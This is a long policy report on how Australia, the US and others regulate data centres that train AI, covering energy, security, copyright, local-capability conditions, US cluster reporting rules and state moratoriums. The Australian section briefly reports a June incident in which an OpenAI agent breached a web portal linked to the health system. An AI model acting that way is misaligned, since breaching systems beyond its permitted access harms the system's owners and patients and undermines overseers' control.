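# Regulating AI training at data centres: safety, security, copyright and privacy requirements

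## What is an AI training facility, and what can a rule attached to one reach?

A data centre is a building full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. *Australia's expectations for data centres* (Hickin, 2026) lists the everyday uses as email, cloud storage, video streaming and business software. Governments have long regulated data centres for their use of land, water and electricity, much as they regulate other large industrial sites.

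An AI training facility is a data centre, or part of one, where a company makes an AI model. The company does this in a training run, a long computation that uses large amounts of data to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). The final parameters are called the model weights. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has it. Data centres also run inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. A workload is any computing job at a data centre, including training and inference.

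"AI training facility" is a loose category. Tone Langengen, a witness before a House of Commons committee, divided data centres into traditional cloud sites and AI sites, then divided AI sites into those for inference and those for training. But most data centres that host AI also host other work, and techUK, a British trade association, warns that even "data centre" has no universal definition: Britain's Climate Change Agreements use one and the EU Code of Conduct uses another. A statute about AI training facilities has to define them largely by what their computers are doing, which can change from month to month.

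The usual measure of a site's size is its electrical power in megawatts (MW); 1,000 MW is one gigawatt (GW). Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, DSIT (2025), cites an estimate of 10 to 100 MW for training a model like OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The largest site now proposed in Australia, the Western Downs Digital Park near Dalby in Queensland, would be far bigger, but published figures differ in what they count. Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, gives about 1.44 GW for the computers alone. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) gives a peak of 2.16 GW for the same four halls, and consumption of up to 47 gigawatt-hours a day. That consumption averages nearly 2 GW, so it must include more than the computers, probably cooling. Legislators setting a threshold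 in megawatts would have to specify whether it covers only the computers or other equipment too.

### One training run, start to finish

The work begins away from the chips, where the developer's staff choose a model design and gather data, much of it from the public internet. They remove duplicates and junk, convert the rest into numbers, and copy the result onto storage near the chips. They may have made other copies months earlier and in another country, which matters a good deal in copyright law.

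Once the training run itself starts, the chips process a batch of data and the model makes predictions about it, such as which word comes next in a sentence. Software measures the error in the predictions, works out which way to adjust each weight, adjusts them all slightly, and moves on to the next batch. DSIT describes thousands of chips working in parallel for extended periods, which means weeks or months for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). The chips divide the work and have to exchange results constantly, so they need very fast links. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that, with the technology of the time, a large run needed all its chips in one place.

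Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic. The total is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. For example, ten thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), would perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. DSIT counts a model as large-scale above 10²³ FLOP, a threshold this cluster would pass in about seven hours. Developers released 165 models above that threshold in 2024, up from 30 in 2022.

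Much AI training is far smaller than this. Researchers at University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital trained RETFound, a model that diagnoses eye disease, on 1.6 million retinal images, using 8 to 16 chips for a month. DSIT estimates that this took 2,300 to 4,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A run that draws 10 MW, the low end of the GPT-4 estimate, uses that much in under half an hour. A rule on "AI training" with no size threshold would apply to the eye hospital as well as OpenAI.

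Chips fail during a long training run, so the developer saves the weights at intervals to avoid losing weeks of work. Each saved version, called a checkpoint, is a working model. Early checkpoints perform poorly, but late ones may be nearly as good as the final model, so a security rule that protected only the finished weights would leave valuable checkpoints exposed to theft.

Developers train a model further after the main run, in a stage that *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls enhancement. It includes fine-tuning, which is extra training on narrower data, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of the model's answers guide the adjustments. All of this training, and the tests that show what the model can do, can happen in a different building from the main run.

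Finally, the developer stores the weights or sends them to the data centres that will run the model. Despite their cost, the weights take up little space. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sastry and colleagues point out that a single copy of a model runs on relatively little computing power, so finding every machine running it is extremely difficult. They add that criminals or hostile states could steal the weights and use them with little fear of legal penalties. During the main training run, the model is usually in a known building that has an owner. A facility-level rule, meaning a legal duty or condition that comes with building, running or using a particular data centre, is therefore most effective during that run and becomes less effective once the weights leave.

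### Operator, compute provider, developer

Up to three companies may be involved in a training run. The operator runs the building, including its power, cooling and physical security. The compute provider owns the chips and rents out their use. The developer trains the model. One company can hold all of these roles or only one, and how they are divided determines whether a legal duty falls on a company able to carry it out.

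Meta is the simple case because it builds data centres largely for its own use. When it trains a model in its own building on its own chips, a duty to describe the training data reaches the people who know what data was used, whether the statute applies to the "operator", "provider" or "developer". Know-your-customer rules require compute providers to identify their customers and, in some versions, to report large workloads. They work much less well here, because a company that supplies itself can say it has no customer. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not be able to escape such rules by classing its computing as internal or by failing to name itself as a customer.

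Zerra DC is developing the Western Downs site with two partners, Australian Data Centres and Macquarie Capital. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, signed in September 2026 to lease a data centre there, its first in Australia, according to Dunya News' *Anthropic signs deal for Australia data centre, govt says* (2026). Anthropic will be its own compute provider if it installs its own chips, but if it rents them too, a third company will be involved. If Anthropic trains a model there and the law requires the data centre's operator to disclose the training data, that duty will fall on a landlord that supplies electricity, cooling and physical security and has no reason to see the data.

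Moving the duty to the compute provider would not help much. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably tell training from inference, and can measure how much computing a job has used, from billing records and basic technical data about the hardware. But as of 2024, providers could not check which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. A duty to build a new grid connection, by contrast, makes little sense for a tenant who may leave when the lease ends.

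The roles also shift over time. Hugh Milward, speaking for one of the hyperscale companies (the largest cloud providers), told a House of Commons committee that his firm had started by leasing data-centre capacity in Britain and was increasingly building its own. A company that builds for itself may still host another's work. Sastry and colleagues mention a large Microsoft data centre in Iowa, of the type used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. A law drafted around one ownership arrangement will work badly under another, so it is safer to attach each duty to whichever company carries out the regulated activity.

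### Three layers of rule

Rules on the building deal with energy, water and land. The Australian federal government promised in *AI in Australia's interests*, a July 2026 statement from the Prime Minister, to require large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply and pay their full share of connection costs. Duties like these don't depend on what the computers do, so they would also apply to a site of the same size that streamed films.

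Rules on the operator or compute provider deal with security, customers and records. Some already appear in the expectations Australia published for data centres in March 2026, which Conventus Law says include protecting sensitive data and limiting physical and digital access to the site, alongside items on clean energy. Britain has designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water supply, as its statistics office (ONS) notes. Heim and colleagues would go much further. They want compute providers to secure models, keep records of who used how much computing, verify what customers report about large workloads, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. Their precedents are airlines, which check passengers' identities and must sometimes refuse boarding, and banks, which have similar duties under money-laundering law. Security is the part a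 provider cannot deliver alone, because guarding the building does little good if the developer is careless with its own systems.

Rules on the workload cover the training run itself: what data went into it, what the resulting model can do, and which tests the developer must run. The developer holds most of this information. A government can still attach conditions to the use of the building, for example by letting a developer train there only if it has tested the model or paid for the data. Somebody then has to check that the developer has met those conditions. Heim and colleagues suggest that "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the chips processing it, might one day let a developer prove this without revealing its code or data, though in 2024 they said this needed more research.

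### Why governments start from the building

Chips are physical objects, unlike data, algorithms and weights, which are easy to copy and hard to trace. A frontier run needs thousands of chips together. Sastry and colleagues describe facilities that cover up to several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and they cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 MW existed in 2023. Most are probably easy to find in satellite images. Chips can also be counted, and whoever holds them can deny a user access, by cutting the power if necessary.

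A training facility also cannot move once it is built, but until then the developer can choose its location. DSIT notes that training tolerates delays of over a tenth of a second between user and machine, so the site can be overseas. A government therefore has most influence while the developer still wants something from it, usually a permit. When the Australian Government released its expectations, it said that its regulatory processes would prioritise the proposals most closely aligned with them. This gives the expectations some force, although they are not binding on their own.

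The influence goes only as far as the permit, however. On 25 November 2026, 58 days after the referral began, Australia's environment regulator decided that the Western Downs project needed no further federal assessment. As Sean explains, the question under the federal law is whether a project is likely to harm things such as threatened species and listed wetlands. The regulator found that this one was not, so it had no approval to which it could attach conditions, on AI or anything else. Western Downs Regional Council decides next. It has no deadline and, by a campaign group's count, 598 public submissions to consider. A rural council can judge traffic and water, but it seems unlikely to be able to judge whether a developer has tested a model properly.

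Sastry and colleagues note that a regulator who has located a data centre still does not know which models are on it. To find out, the regulator would need the owners to monitor how customers use the computers, separate AI workloads from the rest, and report what they found, and customers have legitimate reasons to object to that. The argument for trying anyway is that regulating models only once they are in use comes too late if the weights have already leaked or if the model does damage inside the company that made it. That is a good argument for regulating development, but a weaker one for doing so through the data centre, since a government with jurisdiction over the developer can regulate the developer directly.

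Judging from cases like Western Downs rather than a count of statutes, most data-centre law in force concerns the building, with exceptions such as the data-protection duties that cloud companies already have in Europe. New rules also tend to start with the building. In August 2026, Australia's federal, state and territory leaders agreed to develop mandatory national standards for large data centres, covering energy, water, land use and skills, as w.media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026) reported. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, noticed a further reference to conditions on AI training but could not tell what it meant. A month later, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gave those conditions their own chapter in a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), with headings on security and safety,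 local capability, and support for writers, musicians, artists and journalists. This report covers rules of that kind, which apply to the companies and to the training itself.

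## What has Australia proposed for large data centres and AI training?

In early December 2026, Australia had no law aimed at AI training facilities. The federal government had published guidance in March and planned to pass binding rules in early 2027. The guidance concerns buildings and the companies that run them. The planned law, the Australian Standards for AI (the AI standards), would also cover training runs and the developers of frontier models.

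### From guidance to a planned law

The Australian Government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The plan sets a direction but does not introduce rules. One of its three goals, to "capture the opportunity", involves bringing in money from overseas, strengthening Australia's own AI industry and improving the country's digital infrastructure. These aims can conflict, because a condition that helps local firms burdens the foreign company that has to meet it.

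The Australian Government published *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* on 23 March 2026. Its five expectations cover the national interest, energy, water, skills, and research and local capability. For example, companies should secure new clean generation or storage to offset their demand, and use non-potable water where they can. The expectations apply to new and expanded sites, including co-location centres (buildings where several companies rent space), hyperscale sites and "AI factories" (large AI computing centres). They do not apply to "small-scale edge or on-site enterprise data centres", which are roughly small sites close to users and server rooms on businesses' own premises.

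The list includes AI factories, but none of the government's five expectations concerns the models produced there. A company could meet all five without testing its model or getting permission to use any of its training data.

The document mostly uses "should", and *From patchwork to playbook*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, classes it as non-binding guidance. *AI data centres in Australia*, by the law firm Mallesons, complains that the expectations are "framed as demands" when investors need the government to remove obstacles, starting with the difficulty of getting a grid connection. Both descriptions are fair, since a company can lawfully ignore the expectations but may lose priority in federal assessments if it does.

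The government changed its approach on 15 July, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese argued in a speech at the University of Sydney that AI needs Australian land, energy and computing power, and "that means we can set the terms". He added that Australia could not reopen negotiations once companies had built what they wanted. Furze (2026), in *Australia Just Set the Terms for AI*, quotes the speech and agrees that terms should be set while data centres are still being planned.

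In a release the same day, the Prime Minister of Australia promised to replace the March document's "should" with legal obligations, and brought AI training into the same framework as large data centres. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department to speed up the work, with legislation expected early in 2027. According to Corrs' *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, the Office is to design the standards after consulting industry and trading partners, and companies are to get streamlined approvals in exchange for mandatory conditions. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Australia tells AI data centres to put back more power* that none of this was law yet.

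National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets state and territory leaders, endorsed mandatory standards on 26 August. Its agreements are political commitments and do not change the law by themselves. The endorsement mattered because the states control most planning decisions on data centres, so a federal scheme that promises faster approvals needs their help.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) then consulted the public for three weeks, from 18 September to 9 October. The consultation notice, *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (PM&C, 2026), lists six topics: energy, water, community engagement and location, effects on infrastructure and communities, workforce skills, and the thresholds at which requirements would apply. It does not list security, copyright or local research, although its title mentions AI training. PM&C said it would consider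 the public's answers alongside "targeted stakeholder engagement". The details of the training conditions seem more likely to come from that engagement than from the public's answers.

In the most recent step, Albanese announced mandatory safety and security protections on 10 November, including six planned duties on frontier developers. The announcement was prompted by a government review of a June incident in which an OpenAI agent breached a web portal linked to the health system. The review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, has chapters on reporting obligations, regulatory frameworks and criminal offences. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. But as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out, the review creates no new duty. It recommends that officials consider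 deadlines for reporting certain incidents, but sets no reporting rule or start date.

### Requirements for large data centres

In one of the consultation paper's two main parts, PM&C proposes that large data centres contribute to the energy transition, minimise water use, impose no net costs on consumers and communities, engage with local people and councils, and help build skills. These proposals closely follow the March expectations, but costs and communities now have their own headings, and the requirements are meant to become law. The July release adds that large data centres must cut their power use when the grid needs it. Training may meet this requirement more easily than inference because a developer can stop a run and restart it from the last checkpoint, though the developer would still be paying for thousands of idle chips in the meantime.

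The power requirement is the expensive one, and the government has described it in several ways. In July it promised to require data centres to underwrite their own new supply. Corrs' lawyers describe "net power generation", and Stanciuc's headline describes data centres as putting back more than they take out. In a September heading, PM&C returned to the March wording, a "positive contribution" to the energy transition.

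These formulas can require quite different amounts of new generation. The published figure for the Western Downs site is up to 47 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 17,000 gigawatt-hours a year at that rate. A duty to match consumption would mean backing about that much new generation, and a duty to be a net generator would mean backing more. A "positive contribution" could be far less. The measurement period also matters, because if the law counts annual totals, a data centre could match its use with solar farms and still draw on coal or gas every night.

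### Conditions for AI training

PM&C's chapter on training conditions is partly a list of conditions and partly a case for having the training at all. Only two of its four headings are worded as things for a company to do: invest in local capability, and support people who work in the creative and media sectors. The security heading, "Australia's security and safety will benefit from AI training", describes an advantage for the country. In the last heading, PM&C promises companies a simple and consistent regulatory approach with faster approvals.

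Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that Australia's cyber chief was also pushing Anthropic and OpenAI to train in the country. If the main security benefit comes from having frontier developers in Australia and on good terms with the government, a demanding security condition could put that benefit at risk. But having developers in the country does not by itself give the government a right to see their models.

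A parliamentary committee proposed a more definite condition in October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports its advice that companies should be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. This clearly places the duty on companies that train models in Australia, but it depends on the government being able to refuse permission. Australia currently has no licence for AI training, so Parliament would have to create one or attach the duty to some other approval.

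"Early" access also needs a definition. Access a week before public release would give agencies time to look for obvious dangers and warn the people who run vulnerable systems. Access to checkpoints during training would give agencies more time, but the model would be less capable, and the weights could be stolen from one more place.

"Support" for the creative sector could mean anything from paying for licences to funding arts grants. The July promise that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control was narrower and stronger.

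### Investment in local capability and research

The condition on local capability has the longest history, because it grew out of the fifth March expectation. In that expectation, the Australian Government asks "providers of large-scale compute" to give Australian start-ups, innovative small businesses, researchers and not-for-profits access to computing "on favourable terms". These providers include the large cloud companies and the neoclouds, newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips. The Government also expects providers making major investments to post engineers and researchers to Australia, build local technical skills and invest in Australian supply chains. The September heading, "Invest in local capability, skills, research and innovation", nearly summarises this expectation.

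The expectation would need some redrafting to become a legal duty, starting with who owes it. A cloud company that rents out chips is plainly a provider of compute, but a developer that installs its own chips in a leased hall and uses them all itself is arguably a consumer, and might say the expectation doesn't apply to it. Anthropic could be in that position at Western Downs. The landlord would have no chips to share, so the training condition would have to name the developer.

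"Favourable terms" also leaves the amount unclear, and might mean a small discount on a handful of chips. The parliamentary committee's final report goes further and recommends reserving computing capacity for domestic use, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. A reserved share is easier to check than a favourable price, because a regulator can compare the capacity set aside with the total without working out what a fair price would have been.

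Even a small share of the largest sites would provide a lot of computing. One per cent of the roughly 1.44 gigawatts planned for the computers at Western Downs is about 14 megawatts, within the range Britain's technology department cites for training a model like GPT-4. It would also power more than two thousand simultaneous runs like the one that produced RETFound, the eye-disease model. It is unclear whether Australia has enough researchers with the data and staff to use that much computing.

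Some Australian technology companies think access to other people's chips is the wrong aim. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reports that they told a parliamentary hearing in October that the government should build domestic capability from the ground up and not rely solely on American companies training their models in Australia. They wanted it to buy from local firms in the national interest, bypassing free trade agreements if necessary. Those agreements commonly limit how far a government can favour domestic suppliers, so a legal duty on foreign developers to use Australian supply chains might also face objections under them.

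Their argument has some merit. A start-up with cheap time on an American company's chips can train a model, but it depends on that company for as long as the arrangement lasts. Government contracts would give it revenue and experience that it could keep. But buying from local suppliers requires nothing of a foreign developer, so the government could do it whether or not anyone trains a frontier model in Australia. The condition makes most sense for things that only a frontier developer can offer, such as large amounts of computing power and researchers who know how to use it.

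Skills appear in both parts of the paper. The March expectations for building operators mention apprenticeships and other structured training, which suggests a focus on the people who build and maintain data centres. The condition on AI training groups skills with research and innovation, which points to engineers and scientists. A company that trains AI in a building it owns might have both duties, and it could try to count one programme towards both unless the law separates them.

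### What the parliamentary committee recommended

Parliament set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in August 2026 to examine, among other things, whether existing laws were adequate and how much data sovereignty mattered. On 12 October, the committee sent Albanese early advice. Xinhua reports that, besides early access to models, it recommended reviewing copyright settings and placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told the inquiry that his company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June.

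The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the committee's letter, and one senator's worry about interference. Although this is only an accusation, it is a reason for some caution in treating the letter as outside pressure on the government.

The committee delivered its final report about a week before its 30 November deadline. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, published on 24 November, reports more than 40 recommendations. They include an AI Safety Regulator, which Albanese had already flagged on 10 November, and a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. The committee also wants developers to pay creators whose work they train on, with penalties for companies that don't comply. Telecompaper reports that the committee supports data centres and frontier training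 in Australia, along with national standards on energy and water and conditions on companies that train advanced models. The recommendations don't bind the government, but on these points they are close to what it had already said it would do.

Several technology executives called the recommendations a solid start if the government acts on them, according to Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*. One of them, Charlie Farah of the data company Qlik, particularly welcomed the attention to data governance. The companies quoted sell or use business software and probably wouldn't have to meet the training conditions themselves, so their approval is weak evidence of how frontier developers will react. APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, welcomed the finding that creators must keep control of their work. The title of its response, *The certainty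 AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), indicates that it wants creators to exercise that control through licensing. The committee also heard evidence that managers often impose AI on staff, and it recommended earlier consultation in workplaces. That recommendation concerns the use of AI and isn't tied to where it is trained.

David Pocock, an independent senator on the committee, made the sharpest criticism in a 69-page dissent. CPA's *Pocock* (2026), an article in the newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia, summarises it. He accuses the major parties of rushing to attract American AI companies based on vague benefits and "unrealistic promises of 'leverage'". He wants to pause all data-centre approvals until strict rules are in place, including a ban on gas as a primary power source and a continuing role for local government in decisions. He would leave copyright law as it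 is and enforce it.

Pocock also proposes a 5% levy on data-centre revenue, which he had already suggested in October, as The Point's *'Imagine siding with the tech bros'* reported. The levy would be easy to apply to a landlord that collects rent but much harder to apply to a company that trains models in its own building, because that building has no customers and so no obvious revenue. Unless the law assigned a notional rent to such sites, the levy would favour the largest companies, which can afford to build their own. Labor and the Coalition together have enough votes to pass the AI standards without Pocock, so his proposals are more likely to influence amendments than to decide whether the bill passes.

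### What the law still has to settle

PM&C sought comment on the size thresholds in September. The March exemptions are defined by type of site and give no numerical size limit, which is tolerable in guidance but risky in a statute. A company that runs a very large centre solely for its own use might claim that it is an "on-site enterprise" data centre. The claim would probably fail, since the March document expressly includes hyperscale sites and AI factories, but a limit in megawatts would prevent the argument. The training conditions need a separate threshold, based on the size of the run or the capability of the model, because a megawatt limit could miss a developer that spreads its training over several smaller sites.

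Whether to cover existing sites is more contentious. The March expectations cover only new and expanded developments, but Pocock wants transitional arrangements that would bring in data centres already operating or under construction. In Western Downs, the local council could approve the country's largest proposed site before Parliament passes the law. If the law exempts approved projects, that site might not be subject to the rules that Albanese said Australia had to settle before companies built.

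Exempting existing data centres from new building requirements would not justify exempting the AI training inside them. Changing the cooling system or power supply of a finished building is expensive, and its owners can reasonably complain that they invested under different rules. A duty to show a new model to security agencies requires no construction, so it could apply to the next training run in any building, however old, without much unfairness.

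It is only partly clear how the federal government and the states would divide the work. Gilbert + Tobin, another law firm, describes the present arrangements as fragmented. New South Wales treats large data centres as state significant development, Victoria commonly sends major proposals to a minister for assessment, and South Australia uses a pathway for essential infrastructure. According to the firm, the national framework announced in July was intended to replace these arrangements. By September, PM&C was saying that the standards would "complement, not duplicate" state planning and approval processes. This is easier for the states to accept, but developers would still need state planning approval and would have federal duties as well. Approvals would speed up only if the states changed their own procedures or agreed to accept federal checks in place of theirs.

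The July release promises a streamlined process, apparently a single procedure, for verifying compliance with energy, water, safety and other requirements. These checks require very different skills. Energy and water authorities already have staff who can check a power contract or a water meter, while an AI Safety Regulator could examine a model but would be poorly suited to inspecting cooling towers. Companies could still have a single point of contact if several agencies do the work behind it. The penalties probably have to differ as well. A fine may be enough for a data centre that uses too much water, but a developer spending billions of dollars on a training run could treat the same fine as a minor expense, in which case the government would need the power to stop the run.

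## What have other governments required of data centres that train AI?

The United States has already tried much of what Australia is planning. Between 2023 and 2025, its government collected reports on large training projects and drew up lease conditions for data centres on federal land, under which officials would have evaluated the models. It dropped both policies after the change of president. British and EU policy on data centres, including schemes with "AI" in their names, mostly concerns power, planning and money.

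### Reporting large clusters

On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety that directed the Commerce Department to impose two reporting duties (Federal Register, 2023). Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster (a set of linked machines that can work on one job) had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health) had to describe their current and planned training, say who held the model weights, and explain how they protected the weights and the training process. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws.

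The order set interim thresholds for both duties. A cluster was covered if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits a second, and could together theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training. Nvidia's H100, a leading training chip of the time, could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly used, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to reach the threshold.

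The threshold for models was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster just over the threshold for clusters, running at 40% of its theoretical maximum speed, would complete such a run in about 29 days. A cluster a third of that size would not be subject to the cluster duty but could complete the same run in about three months, and the developer would still have to report the run.

For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. About 2,500 H100s could finish that run in just over a day. A cluster threshold low enough to catch it would also catch much ordinary computing, so regulating these runs depends almost entirely on the duty on the developer.

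Under the cluster duty, the government would have learned where the chips were, which a regulator needs to know first, but not what they were being used for. The duty applied to whoever held the chips, so at a site like Western Downs, a landlord that supplied only the hall and the power would probably have had nothing to report.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reporting permanent. Companies would email BIS every quarter about any run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. BIS would send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

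BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster by raising the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. The new definition covered machines "transitively connected" by data-centre networking, so if machine A is linked to B and B to C, all three count as one cluster. A developer would no longer have been able to avoid the duty by splitting a cluster between two neighbouring buildings with fast links. This probably made the rule better suited to training, but less clearly tied to a facility.

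The proposed rule covered anyone located in the United States and any company organised under US law, including its foreign branches. An American developer that trained a large enough model in Australia would therefore have had to report the run to the US government, although a subsidiary incorporated in Australia might not have been covered.

The reporting burden looked small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Even several times that would be trivial for companies that can afford 100,000 chips. A stronger objection is that the reports would list clusters, security measures and test results, which would be valuable to a spy. BIS promised to treat the reports as confidential and asked for advice on how to store them.

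Some of this reporting did happen, through a mandatory survey that BIS sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. So the US government required information about frontier training more than two years before Australia published its expectations for data centres.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The proposed rule would have required companies to report information but would not have let BIS stop a training run. Because Congress had not voted for the reporting duty, a new president could end it without a vote. Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and BIS never finalised the rule.

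### Federal land with conditions attached

The Federal Register's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) is an order that Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on their land that developers could lease for a "frontier AI data center". The developers would own the buildings, and the target was for the data centres to be at full capacity by the end of 2027.

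The definition covered any data centre that a company could use to develop, in a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the best of its day. It set no threshold in megawatts or operations. This kind of definition doesn't go out of date, but it leaves room for argument about which buildings qualify. This uncertainty matters less in a competition for land, where officials choose the winners, than in a statute with penalties.

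Applicants had to describe the frontier training they intended to do at the site, along with their security measures. The winners would then sign leases with conditions on all three layers:

- **Building:** The companies would procure enough new clean power for the data centre and pay all the costs, including transmission lines, environmental reviews and eventual decommissioning.
- **Operator and compute provider:** They would follow government standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights, and report who was investing in the site.
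- **Workload:** They would sign an agreement with the Commerce Department to help its AI Safety Institute evaluate models for national-security and other serious risks. They would also take part in regular assessments of those models and offer the government access to them for national-security uses.

Several of these terms were more precise than their Australian counterparts. New clean power had to match the data centre's use hour by hour, whereas an annual total can be met without clean power at night. Australia's March expectations refer to "favourable terms" for local access to computing, while the US order required a plan to offer spare capacity to start-ups and small firms on non-discriminatory terms. But the order excluded capacity dedicated to frontier training, so a developer that used every chip for that purpose would have had no capacity to offer.

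The evaluation term, as printed in the Federal Register, covered any model that a company built, obtained, altered, used or kept on the site, including through its work there, so a developer could not have avoided it simply by training a model elsewhere and bringing in the weights. But companies only had to cooperate with evaluations, and the order did not set a test that a model had to pass or allow officials to block its release if the results were bad. The departments could also leave out a term if they decided it did not serve national defence, national security or the public interest.

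The government could ask for all this because it was the landlord. It did not need a licensing system for AI training, since a company that disliked the terms could build on private land. This made the conditions simple to impose, but they applied only to companies that wanted federal land enough to accept them.

The order lasted six months, and no company appears to have signed a lease under its terms. The order shows that officials could write such conditions, but not whether developers would have accepted them or the government could have enforced them.

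### Faster permits without conditions on training

The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order of 23 July 2025, revoked Biden's land order. It covers "data center projects" with more than 100 MW of new load for AI training, inference, simulation or generating synthetic data. The order uses workload only to decide which projects qualify for help, which includes loans, grants, tax incentives, federal land and faster environmental permits. It sets no conditions on what a developer trains or how it tests the result.

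The order also weakens one of the government's existing points of influence. Federal money can trigger an environmental review if the agency has enough control over how a project uses it. The order presumes that an agency lacks this control when its assistance covers less than half of a project's cost, so a data centre could receive a very large federal loan without the loan itself triggering a review.

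Later US policy has gone in the same direction. *Regulating the data centre boom* (Boulougouris, Earl and colleagues, 2026) describes relaxed environmental rules on water, faster grid connections and quicker permits on federal land. It identifies one area where the US government has become stricter, which is investment from countries it regards as adversaries. That rule concerns who owns a data centre, so a trusted investor can buy one without answering questions about the models inside, at least under the policies the paper describes.

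The US government sets security requirements for AI computing that it controls. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an order creating an AI platform for scientific research at the Department of Energy, requires the platform to meet federal cybersecurity and supply-chain standards. These requirements do not extend to private training sites. Private sites may still be subject to export controls and cybersecurity laws, but those do not amount to a permit requirement for training.

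### Moratoriums

The bluntest measure is a moratorium, a temporary ban on building. Moratoriums became popular in the United States in 2026, and the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud More Moratoriums on Data Centers* counts 14 states that had considered one or were doing so by June. Maine's legislature was the first to pass one, which would have covered data centres rated above 20 MW until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April, saying she supported a moratorium but wanted an exemption for a project already under way at a former mill.

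New York became the first US state to pause permits for large data centres. According to Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July that pauses discretionary state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until a state agency finishes an environmental impact study. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, so the pause could last much longer.

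ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large Scale Data Centers* lists concerns about energy, water, air quality and noise as reasons for New York's pause. These have little to do with AI itself. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that projects with a combined demand of nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May, and that more than 8 gigawatts of this had joined the queue in 2025.

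However, New York's order depends partly on what the computers do. Foley notes that it exempts data centres used primarily for certain purposes, including manufacturing, medical care and education. A hospital group's data centre could therefore get a permit when a frontier developer's identical building could not. Someone will have to decide what "primarily" means, and a company could change how it uses the building after getting the permit. A state that grants exemptions by use therefore needs a way to check use, even if it is concerned only about the electricity grid.

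New York's legislature also passed a broader bill on data centres. It was still waiting for Hochul's decision on 2 September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

The federal moratorium bill is much more ambitious and does tie construction to AI safety. The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws ensuring that the federal government reviews and approves AI products as safe and effective before their release. The laws would also have to protect workers from displacement by AI, share the industry's wealth, prevent higher electricity bills and give local communities a veto over new sites. Even then, the ban would end only if one of the new laws expressly ended it. Representative Alexandria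 Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June. In *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), her office describes the bill's purpose as addressing AI's economic, environmental and safety impacts.

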